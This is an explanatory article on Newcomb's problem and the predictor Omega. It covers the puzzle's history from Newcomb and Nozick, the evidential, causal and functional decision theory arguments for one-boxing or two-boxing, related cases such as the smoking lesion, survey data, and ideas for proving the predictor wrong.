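# Newcomb's problem and the predictor Omega: what to choose, and whether the predictor can be beaten

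## What is Omega, and what choice does it offer?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy and mathematics that studies how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. A being that is remarkably good at prediction, which many writers now call Omega, sets two boxes in front of a person. One box holds $1,000. The other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what Omega predicted the person would do. The person may take both boxes or only the second. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. Decision theorists have disagreed about the right choice ever since. People have also proposed many ways to outwit Omega, some serious and some not.

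### The boxes and the order of events

Authors name the boxes differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a transparent box, in which the chooser (the person facing Omega) sees $1,000, and an opaque box, which may hold $1 million. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. In some versions both boxes are closed, but that makes no difference as long as the chooser is sure that one of them contains $1,000.

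Nozick gave a compact statement of the problem in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column that consists mostly of Nozick's own text. The events come in this order:

1. Omega examines the chooser. Nozick suggested picturing a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains in order to test a theory of human psychology.
2. Omega predicts whether the chooser will one-box or two-box.
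3. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and leaves the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. (Nozick's being also leaves it empty for anyone it expects to decide by a random event.)
4. The chooser takes one box or both.

There are four possible results:

| | Omega predicted one-boxing, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Omega predicted two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty |
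|---|---|---|
| The chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The chooser two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega predicts correctly, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000. If Omega predicts wrongly, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

Before choosing, the chooser knows the amounts, the rule for filling the opaque box, the fact that Omega has already acted, and how well Omega has predicted other people's choices. Omega knows that the chooser knows this, the chooser knows that Omega knows, and so on. Only the prediction and the contents of the opaque box are hidden from the chooser, who could work out either one from the other.

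Omega fills the box before the choice, and this order matters a great deal. If Omega waited to see the choice before putting the money in, or always put the million in but removed it through a trapdoor when somebody reached for both boxes, then giving up $1,000 would secure the million, and hardly anyone would object to doing so. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already either in the box or not when the chooser acts, and nothing the chooser does will change that. The choice and the contents still tend to match, because both depend on what the chooser was like when Omega examined them.

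Several authors have used vivid details to show that the boxes' contents are already fixed when the chooser decides. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) has the being make its prediction yesterday, and asks the reader to imagine boxes with glass backs and a wife across the table who can see what is in them. Nozick imagined somebody staring into the far side of the opaque box for a week before the choice. In Gardner's column, Nozick also reports an odder version from Newcomb, in which the predictor leaves a slip of paper in the box with an integer written on it, and the chooser gets the million only if the integer is prime. Newcomb thought this made trouble for anyone who believed that the choice affects the box backward in time, since no choice can make a number prime. Nozick was not convinced, because a believer in backward causation could answer that the choice affects which number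 the predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime. Most statements of the problem avoid the issue by ruling out backward causation, as *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a French account from 2026, does explicitly.

### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

Accuracy, written R, is the probability that the prediction matches the choice. A predictor with R = 1 never errs, and one with R = 0.99 errs on average once in a hundred predictions.

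Nozick required only that the being's predictions are almost certainly right. Newcomb did not insist on perfection either, according to Wolpert and Benford (2010) in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. They suggest that Newcomb may have wanted to avoid paradoxes about time, which a very good but imperfect predictor does not raise. Some philosophers hold that a perfect predictor amounts to a time machine, because if the future choice completely settles the prediction, the prediction looks like an effect that comes before its cause.

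If Omega cannot err, the table also shrinks to two possible results, because nobody ever receives $1,001,000 or $0. It is then unclear what a question such as "what would a two-boxer get if the opaque box were full?" is about, since the situation it describes cannot arise. According to the entry on Omega at LessWrong, a web forum where much informal work on these puzzles appears, a perfect predictor can leave such hypothetical questions without a defined answer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that infallibility should not affect the choice. According to the abstract in PhilPapers' *causal decision theory* listing, the belief that it makes a difference is irrational and comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

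A chooser could not tell from experience whether a predictor was perfect or just very accurate. Versions of the problem usually convey Omega's skill by giving it a record, such as 100 correct predictions out of 100, or 67 out of 67. But a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate would make no mistakes in 100 trials more than a third of the time, and none in 67 trials about half the time. A spotless record is therefore good evidence that Omega is very accurate but poor evidence that it is perfect.

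A predictor's overall accuracy can hide how often it is right about people who make each choice, which is what matters to the chooser. Slate points out that when readers of *Scientific American* wrote in about the problem, they favoured one-boxing by five to two. Somebody who knew nothing about them and predicted "one box" every time would have been right in about 71 per cent of cases. This predictor would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. It would fill the opaque box for everybody, and the two-boxers would all leave with $1,001,000. Calculations normally assume the same value of R for one-boxers and two-boxers.

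Some people doubt that any being could predict human choices so well. The thought experiment asks the chooser to take Omega's ability as given.

### The rules that Omega follows

Over the years writers have attached further conditions to the story, mostly to close off side issues. The longest list is on LessWrong. It is half a joke (Omega is an "alien philosopher-troll" with inscrutable motives), but most of the items do some work:

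- Omega tells the truth about the set-up and has never left out an important feature of it. A chooser who suspected a swindle would have a different problem to solve.
- Omega deals with each person only once. Nobody can build up a reputation for one-boxing and cash it in later, and Omega cannot simply learn from the same person's earlier rounds.
- It has a long record of predictions and no known errors.
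- It leaves before the outcome, and automatic machinery does the rest.
- It uses ordinary computation and no time travel. Nor does it control minds, so its record does not come from pushing people into the choice it predicted.
- It builds detailed models of people but makes sure that the models have no experiences. A chooser who is having an experience can thus be certain of being the real person and not a model.

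In other versions, the transparent box burns up or vanishes if the chooser leaves it behind, so neither the chooser nor a friend can collect it later. On LessWrong's list, Omega earns the prize money by selling electricity, so the chooser needn't feel guilty about taking the million.

These conditions are conventions, and not every author follows them. In Nozick's version, the being has already correctly predicted the same person's choices in many other situations. In a version by the philosopher John Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding more or less at random at the last moment, and has always found a note in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace" who had predicted the choice.

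The signature alludes to Laplace's demon, the name later writers gave to an intelligence that Laplace imagined in *Essay on probabilities*. The demon knows every force in nature and the position of every body, so nothing in the future is uncertain to it. Omega only has to know one person well enough to foresee one decision.

### Where the problem and the name come from

Newcomb worked at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, he thought of the puzzle while considering the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. He never published it. Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, a mathematician and physicist at Princeton, told Nozick about it in 1963 at what Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have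 attended". Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", where he called it "a beautiful problem" and wished it were his.

The paper set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". Martin Gardner introduced the problem to the wider public in his "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* in July 1973. Readers sent some 650 pages of letters, which Gardner passed to Nozick, whose report on them became the column of March 1974. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that the predictor could not exist because assuming it did led to a contradiction, and five recommended cheating. Wolpert and Benford recall Gardner saying afterwards that no other column had brought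 in so much mail.

The predictor goes by different names. Nozick called it "the Being", Wolpert and Benford call it a "Wise being", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it a "Predictor". The name Omega appears in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 post on the blog *Overcoming Bias* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In the post, a superintelligence from another galaxy, "whom we shall call Omega", comes to Earth, sets down two boxes in front of a human being and flies away. By June of that year another blog post, *Decisions* (2008), was quoting this version to explain the problem. On LessWrong, Omega now appears in many other dilemmas too. Nozick's version came almost forty years before Yudkowsky's, although Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, presents the story of an alien named Omega as the original formulation.

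### Expected value and dominance

The "two principles of choice" in the title of Nozick's paper are rules that people use every day without naming them.

Expected value is the average payoff of an option, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a shop offers a $30 warranty on a washing machine. One machine in ten breaks down during the warranty period, and a repair costs $200. Going without the warranty has an expected cost of 0.1 × $200, or $20, so a buyer does better on average by declining it. Each buyer who declines pays either $200 or nothing for repairs, and $20 is the average over many buyers. Philosophers often use expected utility instead, which replaces dollars with a measure of how much the outcomes matter to the person. Someone for whom a sudden $200 bill would be a disaster may sensibly buy the warranty.

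Under the dominance principle, one option is better than another if it pays more in every possible state and the choice cannot affect which state occurs. Applying the principle requires no probabilities. For example, if two buses leave for the station at the same moment, follow the same road and are equally comfortable, but one is a dollar cheaper, a passenger on the cheaper bus is a dollar better off whether traffic is heavy or light. The passenger can therefore choose a bus without finding out about the traffic.

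The condition about what the choice can affect is essential. A student might reason that an evening off is pleasant whether they pass or fail tomorrow's exam, so there is no point in studying. This reasoning has the same form as the passenger's, but it fails because studying changes the chance of passing.

Nozick set out Newcomb's four payoffs in two tables, one for the expected value rule and one for the dominance rule. In the expected value table, the columns are a correct and an incorrect prediction, so Omega's accuracy gives the probability of each. In the dominance table, the columns are a full and an empty opaque box, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both. The chooser's act cannot change what is in the opaque box, but it is very strong evidence of what is there. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether that evidence should count.

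## Should you take one box or two?

A person who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news, weighting each payoff by its probability given that act. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act causes. Both would make the same choice in nearly all ordinary decisions, since an act is usually evidence of a good result only because it helps to produce one. In Newcomb's problem, however, a follower of EDT takes one box and a follower of CDT takes two.

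### The evidential calculation

With R as Omega's accuracy, the four possible payoffs give these expected values:

- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

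| Accuracy (R) | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is so low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the transparent one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that with a ratio of only ten to one, any accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. Nozick had presumed that everybody would take both boxes at R = 0.6. Neal, a statistician who favours two-boxing in most versions of the problem, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. Anyone following EDT would take one box at that accuracy, because the expected payoff is $199,000 higher than for taking both.

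A more general test covers cases where Omega predicts one kind of chooser better than the other. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. If a predictor guesses "one box" every time, the difference is zero, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The sums also treat each extra dollar as equally valuable. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that if Riker were right, the two groups would also differ in the ordinary gambles they would accept, and they need not.

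R must also be the probability that Omega is right about this particular chooser, given everything she knows about herself, and a good average record does not guarantee that. Neal takes an example from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle with a 99 per cent record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have just been scoffing at somebody for one-boxing. She can work out before choosing that the oracle will have predicted that she would two-box and left the box empty. She would then learn nothing about the contents from taking one box, so under both EDT and CDT she should take the $1,000. The theories conflict only if nothing the chooser knows changes the probability of a correct prediction, including any initial inclination towards one choice or the other.

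### The causal calculation

CDT uses a single probability that the opaque box is full, and uses it for both acts. Call it p. The expected values are:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever p is. If the chooser thinks the box is almost certainly full, with p = 0.99, two-boxing has an expected payoff of $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. If they think it is almost certainly empty, with p = 0.01, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000. The chooser doesn't need to know p, which is why the calculation doesn't use R.

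CDT holds p fixed because the boxes' contents are already settled when the chooser acts. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the evidential table as a forecast of what one-boxers and two-boxers will earn, but deny that the figures measure the effect of either choice.

David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the disagreement to two kinds of "if" sentence. One-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, such as "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." Two-boxers such as Lewis rely on counterfactual ones, such as "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both." Both sentences can be true of the same person. The counterfactual holds the past fixed and varies only the act and its consequences.

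Some one-boxers dispute that reading. "If I had one-boxed, Omega would have predicted it" is a backtracking conditional, which reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defence of one-boxing, gives the example of somebody who insists on eight hours' sleep. They can truthfully say that if they had got up at six rather than eight, they would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. The same paper allows, however, that causal decision theorists may stipulate that their conditionals do not backtrack, so the two sides still have to argue about which conditional a chooser should act on, and English usage cannot settle that.

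Some two-boxers don't rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle because of counterexamples. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Refuting dominance as a general rule would therefore not be enough to refute two-boxing.

### The friend who can see into the opaque box

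Suppose a friend of the chooser has looked inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to end up with as much money as possible. Whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, she hopes the chooser will take both boxes. She is not allowed to speak, but the chooser knows she would say to take both.

Schwarz's *Preference Reflection*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT, distinguishes this argument from plain dominance. The argument relies on the chooser knowing that anybody who knew what was in the box would rationally prefer to take both boxes. This is awkward for EDT in particular, because its own followers would agree with the friend if they could see what she sees. Their choice would then no longer be evidence about the contents of the box, and two-boxing would pay $1,000 more. So followers of EDT must one-box while knowing that they would prefer to two-box if they learned the contents,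 whatever those were.

A one-boxer can reply that a one-boxer's friend is usually looking at $1,000,000 and regretting the other $1,000, while a two-boxer's friend is usually looking at an empty box. The chooser would rather be in the one-boxer's position. In ordinary life it is sensible to follow the advice of a better-informed person with the same aims, but EDT has to make an exception where the chooser's own act is evidence about what that person has seen. Two-boxers count this exception against the theory.

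### Nozick's inherited disease

Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner argued that dominance reasoning does not apply because the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of the choice. Nozick had considered this objection in his 1969 paper and rejected it because of the following case.

A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and all of S's children will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. The gene also produces a tendency to be scholarly, which neither T nor the man's mother had. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease.

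He then reasons that choosing graduate school would suggest that S is his father and that he will die young, while choosing baseball would suggest that T is his father. He greatly prefers not to die young, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change that fact. If the correlation should not stop him from going to graduate school, it is hard to see why a correlation with a past prediction should stop a chooser from taking $1,000.

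Nozick did not treat the case as decisive. Anyone who uses a clear case as a parallel to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear, since whatever makes it hard might also change the right answer. Nozick held one-boxers to the same requirement, some of whom had said that Newcomb's problem was equivalent to one in which the human openly moves first.

The smoking lesion is the most discussed relative of Nozick's example. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it payoffs that match Newcomb's. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person deciding, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under a simple application of EDT, they should not smoke, because smoking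 would be evidence that they have the lesion. Nearly everyone regards that conclusion as a mistake.

One of several replies from defenders of EDT is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire they can notice. On this view, once someone has noticed the craving, smoking gives them no further evidence that they have the lesion, so EDT permits it. Likewise, once the man in Nozick's story has noticed his scholarly leanings, EDT permits him to go to graduate school.

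In another reply, Richard Jeffrey, who founded the modern version of EDT, proposed choosing only "ratifiable" acts, which still look best on the assumption that one has finally decided on them. In the chapter *Decision*, he tried to distinguish promoting a condition from merely showing a symptom of it by how a person's probabilities change during deliberation.

As Yudkowsky and Soares note, both the tickle defence and ratification can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but that version also two-boxes. Ratification rules out one-boxing but not two-boxing, because a person who has settled on one-boxing expects a full box and would then do $1,000 better by taking both.

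A one-boxer who wants to keep the million must instead explain why the tickle defence works for the lesion and fails for Omega. The usual statement of the problem offers an explanation, since Omega foresees the final choice, and the chooser's inclinations are supposed to leave its accuracy unchanged. Neal presses on this point with a series of four problems:

1. A lesion affects the desire to smoke.
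2. A lesion affects the decision rule a person uses, and through it whether they smoke.
3. A predictor makes one and the same prediction for everybody.
4. Omega makes a separate prediction for each chooser, as in Newcomb's problem.

Neal holds that CDT is right in all four cases and asks one-boxers where they begin to disagree. He thinks EDT already departs from CDT when the lesion affects the decision rule, although Ahmed doubts that such a case is possible. If it is possible, it is the better case to argue about, because it has no predictor.

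### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would be rich, but they get thousands while one-boxers get millions.

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought that anyone who took both boxes must be hoping to outwit Omega, but Nozick pointed out that a believer in dominance fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call the prize a "pre-reward", so that nobody would think the irrational act had earned it.

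The philosopher Ian Wells makes this answer more exact in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Two people face the boxes once a month, each time believing it is the only time and with no memory of earlier rounds. Eva one-boxes and usually gets $1,000,000. Casey two-boxes and usually gets $1,000. With R = 0.9, their average returns are $900,000 and $101,000. A one-boxer cannot just assert that rational people maximize this average return, because EDT uses that quantity and CDT rejects it. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that Eva is richer because she chooses better.

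Wells then gives a case where the same inference fails. A reliable observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for everybody else. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and grows rich. Green-eyed Green takes both and collects $1,000. Blue is richer but gives up $1,000 a month, while Green could not have done better. Suppose that Omega works from a brain scan and fills the box for anyone with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Then Eva, like Blue, grew rich by repeatedly being offered full boxes.

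The analogy is good but not exact. Blue and Green know the colour of their own eyes, so their choices tell them nothing new, and EDT itself would advise both to take two boxes. Eva does not know the result of the brain scan. Wells thinks it is still unfair to compare their bank balances, because the two have had unequal opportunities. One-boxers think Eva's ignorance makes it fair, because the opportunity is correlated with the choice.

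Wells also describes a problem in which opportunities are equal and EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A perfect predictor who has foreseen the player's choice then sets a light:

- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the player will take it for free.
- It is off if the box holds the bill and the player will pay.
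- In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides.

The player may look at the light for free or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. With the light on, paying for the box indicates a certain $3,000 gain, while taking it for free has an evidential value of about $2,667. With the light off, paying has an evidential value of about −$3,667, compared with −$4,000 for taking it for free. A follower of EDT who looks will therefore pay for the box either way. Foreseeing this, they spend the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both players the same chances, so the follower of EDT can't blame the loss on worse opportunities. But followers of CDT lose money in other problems, which weakens any attempt to choose between the theories by winnings alone.

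Underneath the dispute about money is a distinction between having a disposition and performing an act. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the imaginary two-boxer protests that Omega rewards only people with "irrational dispositions", and that it is too late to acquire one. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, offers a plainer case of the same kind: a demon scans people's brains and tortures everyone who is more than minimally rational. It would pay to be irrational in that demon's world, but this does not make irrational acts rational. The causal decision theorist James Joyce likewise grants that it would be better to be the one-boxing type and denies that this is a reason to one-box when the boxes are on the table. (Becoming that type before Omega makes its prediction is another matter, and CDT can recommend it.)

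Lewis hoped one-boxers would at least agree that a predictor might enrich the irrational, but he found that they need not. Suppose Omega announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to act irrationally *by the standards of EDT*. If one-boxing were the irrational act, Omega would fill the box for one-boxers. One-boxing would then be strong evidence of getting the million, which would make it rational by EDT's standards. The same problem arises if two-boxing is the irrational act, so the announcement contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

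### One procedure behind the prediction and the choice

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to get the million without giving up smoking in the lesion case. It grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. According to Arbital, that earlier theory adds an item to the ordinary map of causes and effects: the logical fact of whether the chooser's decision procedure outputs "one-box" or "two-box". This fact affects both Omega's prediction and the chooser's act, so a chooser who reasons about it cannot hold the prediction fixed while comparing the two acts.

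Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows the same, because both are working out the same sum. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". A coincidental match doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

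An FDT chooser decides as if fixing the output of the procedure wherever it runs or somebody models it. In Newcomb's problem the steps are these:

1. Omega's prediction comes from a model of the chooser's decision procedure.
2. If the procedure outputs "one-box", the model does so too, apart from Omega's errors, and the box is probably full. With R = 0.99 this is worth $990,000.
3. If the procedure outputs "two-box", the box is probably empty, and the expected value is $11,000.
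4. The chooser one-boxes.

FDT's figures are the same as EDT's, but the smoking lesion problem shows that the reasoning is different. The lesion does not model anyone's decision, so when an FDT chooser imagines deciding to smoke, the probability of cancer does not change, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT relies on the wrong hypotheticals. Suppose Omega is perfect, and someone asks a two-boxer what would have happened if they had taken only one box. The two-boxer, holding the contents fixed, replies that they would have left with nothing. But then a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Under FDT, the two-boxer would have found the box full.

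They also reject the claim that Omega rewards irrationality. One could easily design a predictor that rewards a bad procedure, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but Omega ignores procedures. It gives the million to anybody who predictably takes one box, for any reason or none, so in their words the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". This answers the charge that Omega discriminates against a theory, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still object that Omega has already carried out its policy by the time of the choice, so the contents of the boxes are fixed.

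FDT has its own difficulties, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede some of them. A procedure that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it output "two-box" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. There is no accepted theory of how to reason about such impossibilities, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what follows from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that the chooser needs to answer only a narrow question about one predictor. These points give some grounds for hope but do not yet provide a method for this kind of reasoning.

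Another gap in functional decision theory (FDT) is that it has no precise definition of a "fair" problem. Its proponents believe that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning roughly one in which the chooser's beliefs are accurate and the payoff depends only on what the chooser does in that problem. But someone could keep a copy of an FDT chooser and fine everybody who acts as the copy does. The fine would depend only on what each chooser does, yet the FDT chooser would always pay it.

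Neal objects that FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that Omega has an accurate model of the chooser. A predictor might instead sort people into groups and predict from what each group has usually done, without modelling anyone's reasoning. If FDT then recommends two-boxing, its followers will be the poor ones, and they can no longer ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. If it recommends one-boxing, a chooser must imagine that had they decided differently, strangers in the past would have done so too, which Neal finds "rather extravagant". Neal also argues that if Omega runs a simulation so detailed that the chooser might be inside it, CDT recommends one-boxing as well, and FDT is unnecessary.

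Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by allowing for crude models. An unreliable calculator is still some guide to what a reliable one will show, and the dependence weakens as the model gets worse but doesn't vanish. This covers a predictor with a rough picture of the chooser's reasoning, but not obviously one that knows only the chooser's age and occupation. For that predictor, FDT's verdict remains unclear even when R is well above 0.5005.

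### Is the problem underspecified?

Wolpert and Benford think the two camps are playing different games. They call the players Fearful and Realist, and describe each game by who controls which probabilities.

In Fearful's game, Omega fixes the probability of each prediction given each choice, and so fixes its own accuracy. The chooser controls only the probability of taking one box or two. If Omega is accurate, the best policy is to one-box. In Realist's game, Omega fixes the overall probability that the box is full, and the chooser's probability of taking one box or two is the same whatever Omega predicted. The best policy is then to two-box, which is worth $1,000 more whatever probability Omega fixed.

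The games cannot both describe the same situation. Suppose the chooser sometimes takes one box and sometimes takes two, and the choice is statistically independent of the prediction, as Realist assumes. Then the probability that Omega predicted one-boxing is the same among one-boxers as among two-boxers. If it is 0.7, Omega is right about 70 per cent of one-boxers and 30 per cent of two-boxers. The two rates always add up to 1, so Omega cannot be right more than half the time about both groups. The games are therefore incompatible for any accuracy R above 0.5, which is why Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a red herring. In their view, the paradox disappears once the problem specifies which game is being played, because expected value and dominance never conflict within either game.

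Neal replies that Realist's game is not a version of Newcomb's problem. If prediction and choice are statistically independent, Omega lacks the predictive skill that defines the problem. Two-boxers do not need to assume this independence. They can agree that one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one, because the choice and the prediction can be correlated without the choice causing the prediction. CDT requires only that the chooser use the same p when evaluating the two acts, however often the predictions come true.

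Neal has the stronger argument. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can consistently believe both that Omega is accurate about each kind of chooser and that the choice is independent of the prediction. But Lewis and other causal decision theorists don't hold the second belief. Even given a full specification of Fearful's probabilities, the two camps still disagree about what to do.

### What people choose

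Newcomb was a one-boxer. According to Wolpert and Benford, he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide about evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

Philosophers are still divided. In the 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2 per cent towards one. The remaining 30 per cent or so were undecided, did not know the problem well enough or held some other view. Readers of LessWrong, where FDT and its relatives are popular, agree with one another much more. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two in the site's 2012 survey. It also reports that among philosophers who took a side, most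 theists favoured one box, while atheists leaned towards two.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews two older experiments with members of the public and adds two larger ones. Participants in the new experiments imagined being on a game show where they could take or refuse $1,000. If a machine had predicted that they would refuse, it had already paid $1,000,000 into their bank account.

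| Study | Answers | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The majority choice changed between the two game-show experiments, although the story was nearly the same. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine used information collected before the show, which made it harder to suppose that the choice could affect the past. It also quizzed participants about all four possible results, while the first had asked only about the two in which the machine was right. The researchers suspect that the quiz mattered more, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and still found a majority for one box. However, they recruited the two groups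 through different websites and excluded more than two-thirds of the participants in each experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The figures are therefore better evidence that wording affects people's choices than of what the public thinks.

Participants also had to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember their choice, and say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A two-boxer who reasons as Joyce does should hope to have taken one box, since that would mean a million in the bank. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment hoped to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

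## What would count as beating Omega?

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the right choice, but both accept the terms of the problem. Other people have tried to beat Omega. Some want more than the $1,000,000 that a one-boxer usually gets. Some want to prove the prediction wrong, even if they get less money. The most ambitious want both, which means taking two boxes, finding the opaque one full and leaving with $1,001,000.

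### More money, a wrong prediction, or both

The four possible results show how these goals come apart:

| Choice | Opaque box | Payoff | More than $1,000,000? | Omega wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | No | No |
| One box | Empty | $0 | No | Yes |
| Both boxes | Full | $1,001,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | No | No |

Only one row pays more than $1,000,000, and Omega is wrong in that row. A chooser who sticks to the two permitted options can therefore get more than $1,000,000 on a single occasion only if Omega is wrong. The chooser can do better by bringing in money from outside the table, for example by betting a bystander that the box is full. *Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post, proposes a coin-tossing scheme with a more modest aim, which is to beat the one-boxer's average ($990,000 when R = 0.99) without counting on $1,001,000 every time.

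A player can prove Omega wrong and still win nothing, as happens when a one-boxer finds the box empty. In Gardner's column, Nozick remarked that no reader had defended one-boxing on the grounds that it leads either to a million dollars or to proof that the Being is fallible, both of which are desirable. At R = 0.99, one in a hundred one-boxers gets this proof, and so does one in a hundred two-boxers, who also gets $1,001,000.

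Wanting to prove Omega wrong is therefore no reason to take both boxes. In *READY, FIRE, AIM*, a humour column in the Pagosa Daily Post, Louis Cannon wonders whether the chance to prove a supercomputer wrong is worth more than $1 million, and decides "Maybe so." Suppose proving Omega wrong is worth $5 million. At R = 0.99, this adds $50,000 to the expected value of each choice, so one-boxing keeps its evidential lead of $979,000. The bonus cancels out at any accuracy if Omega is wrong equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it isn't, somebody who cares only about proving Omega wrong should make the choice for which its error rate is higher.

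The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov valued defiance itself, and wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He was a determinist, but thought that anyone worthy of being called human would prefer free will if it existed. In his view, a one-boxer would get the "damned million" and be a slave. If he took both boxes and God had foreseen it and left out the million, he would at least have cast "a vote, however futile, for free will". If God had blundered, he would have the million and, more importantly, proof that God was not omniscient.

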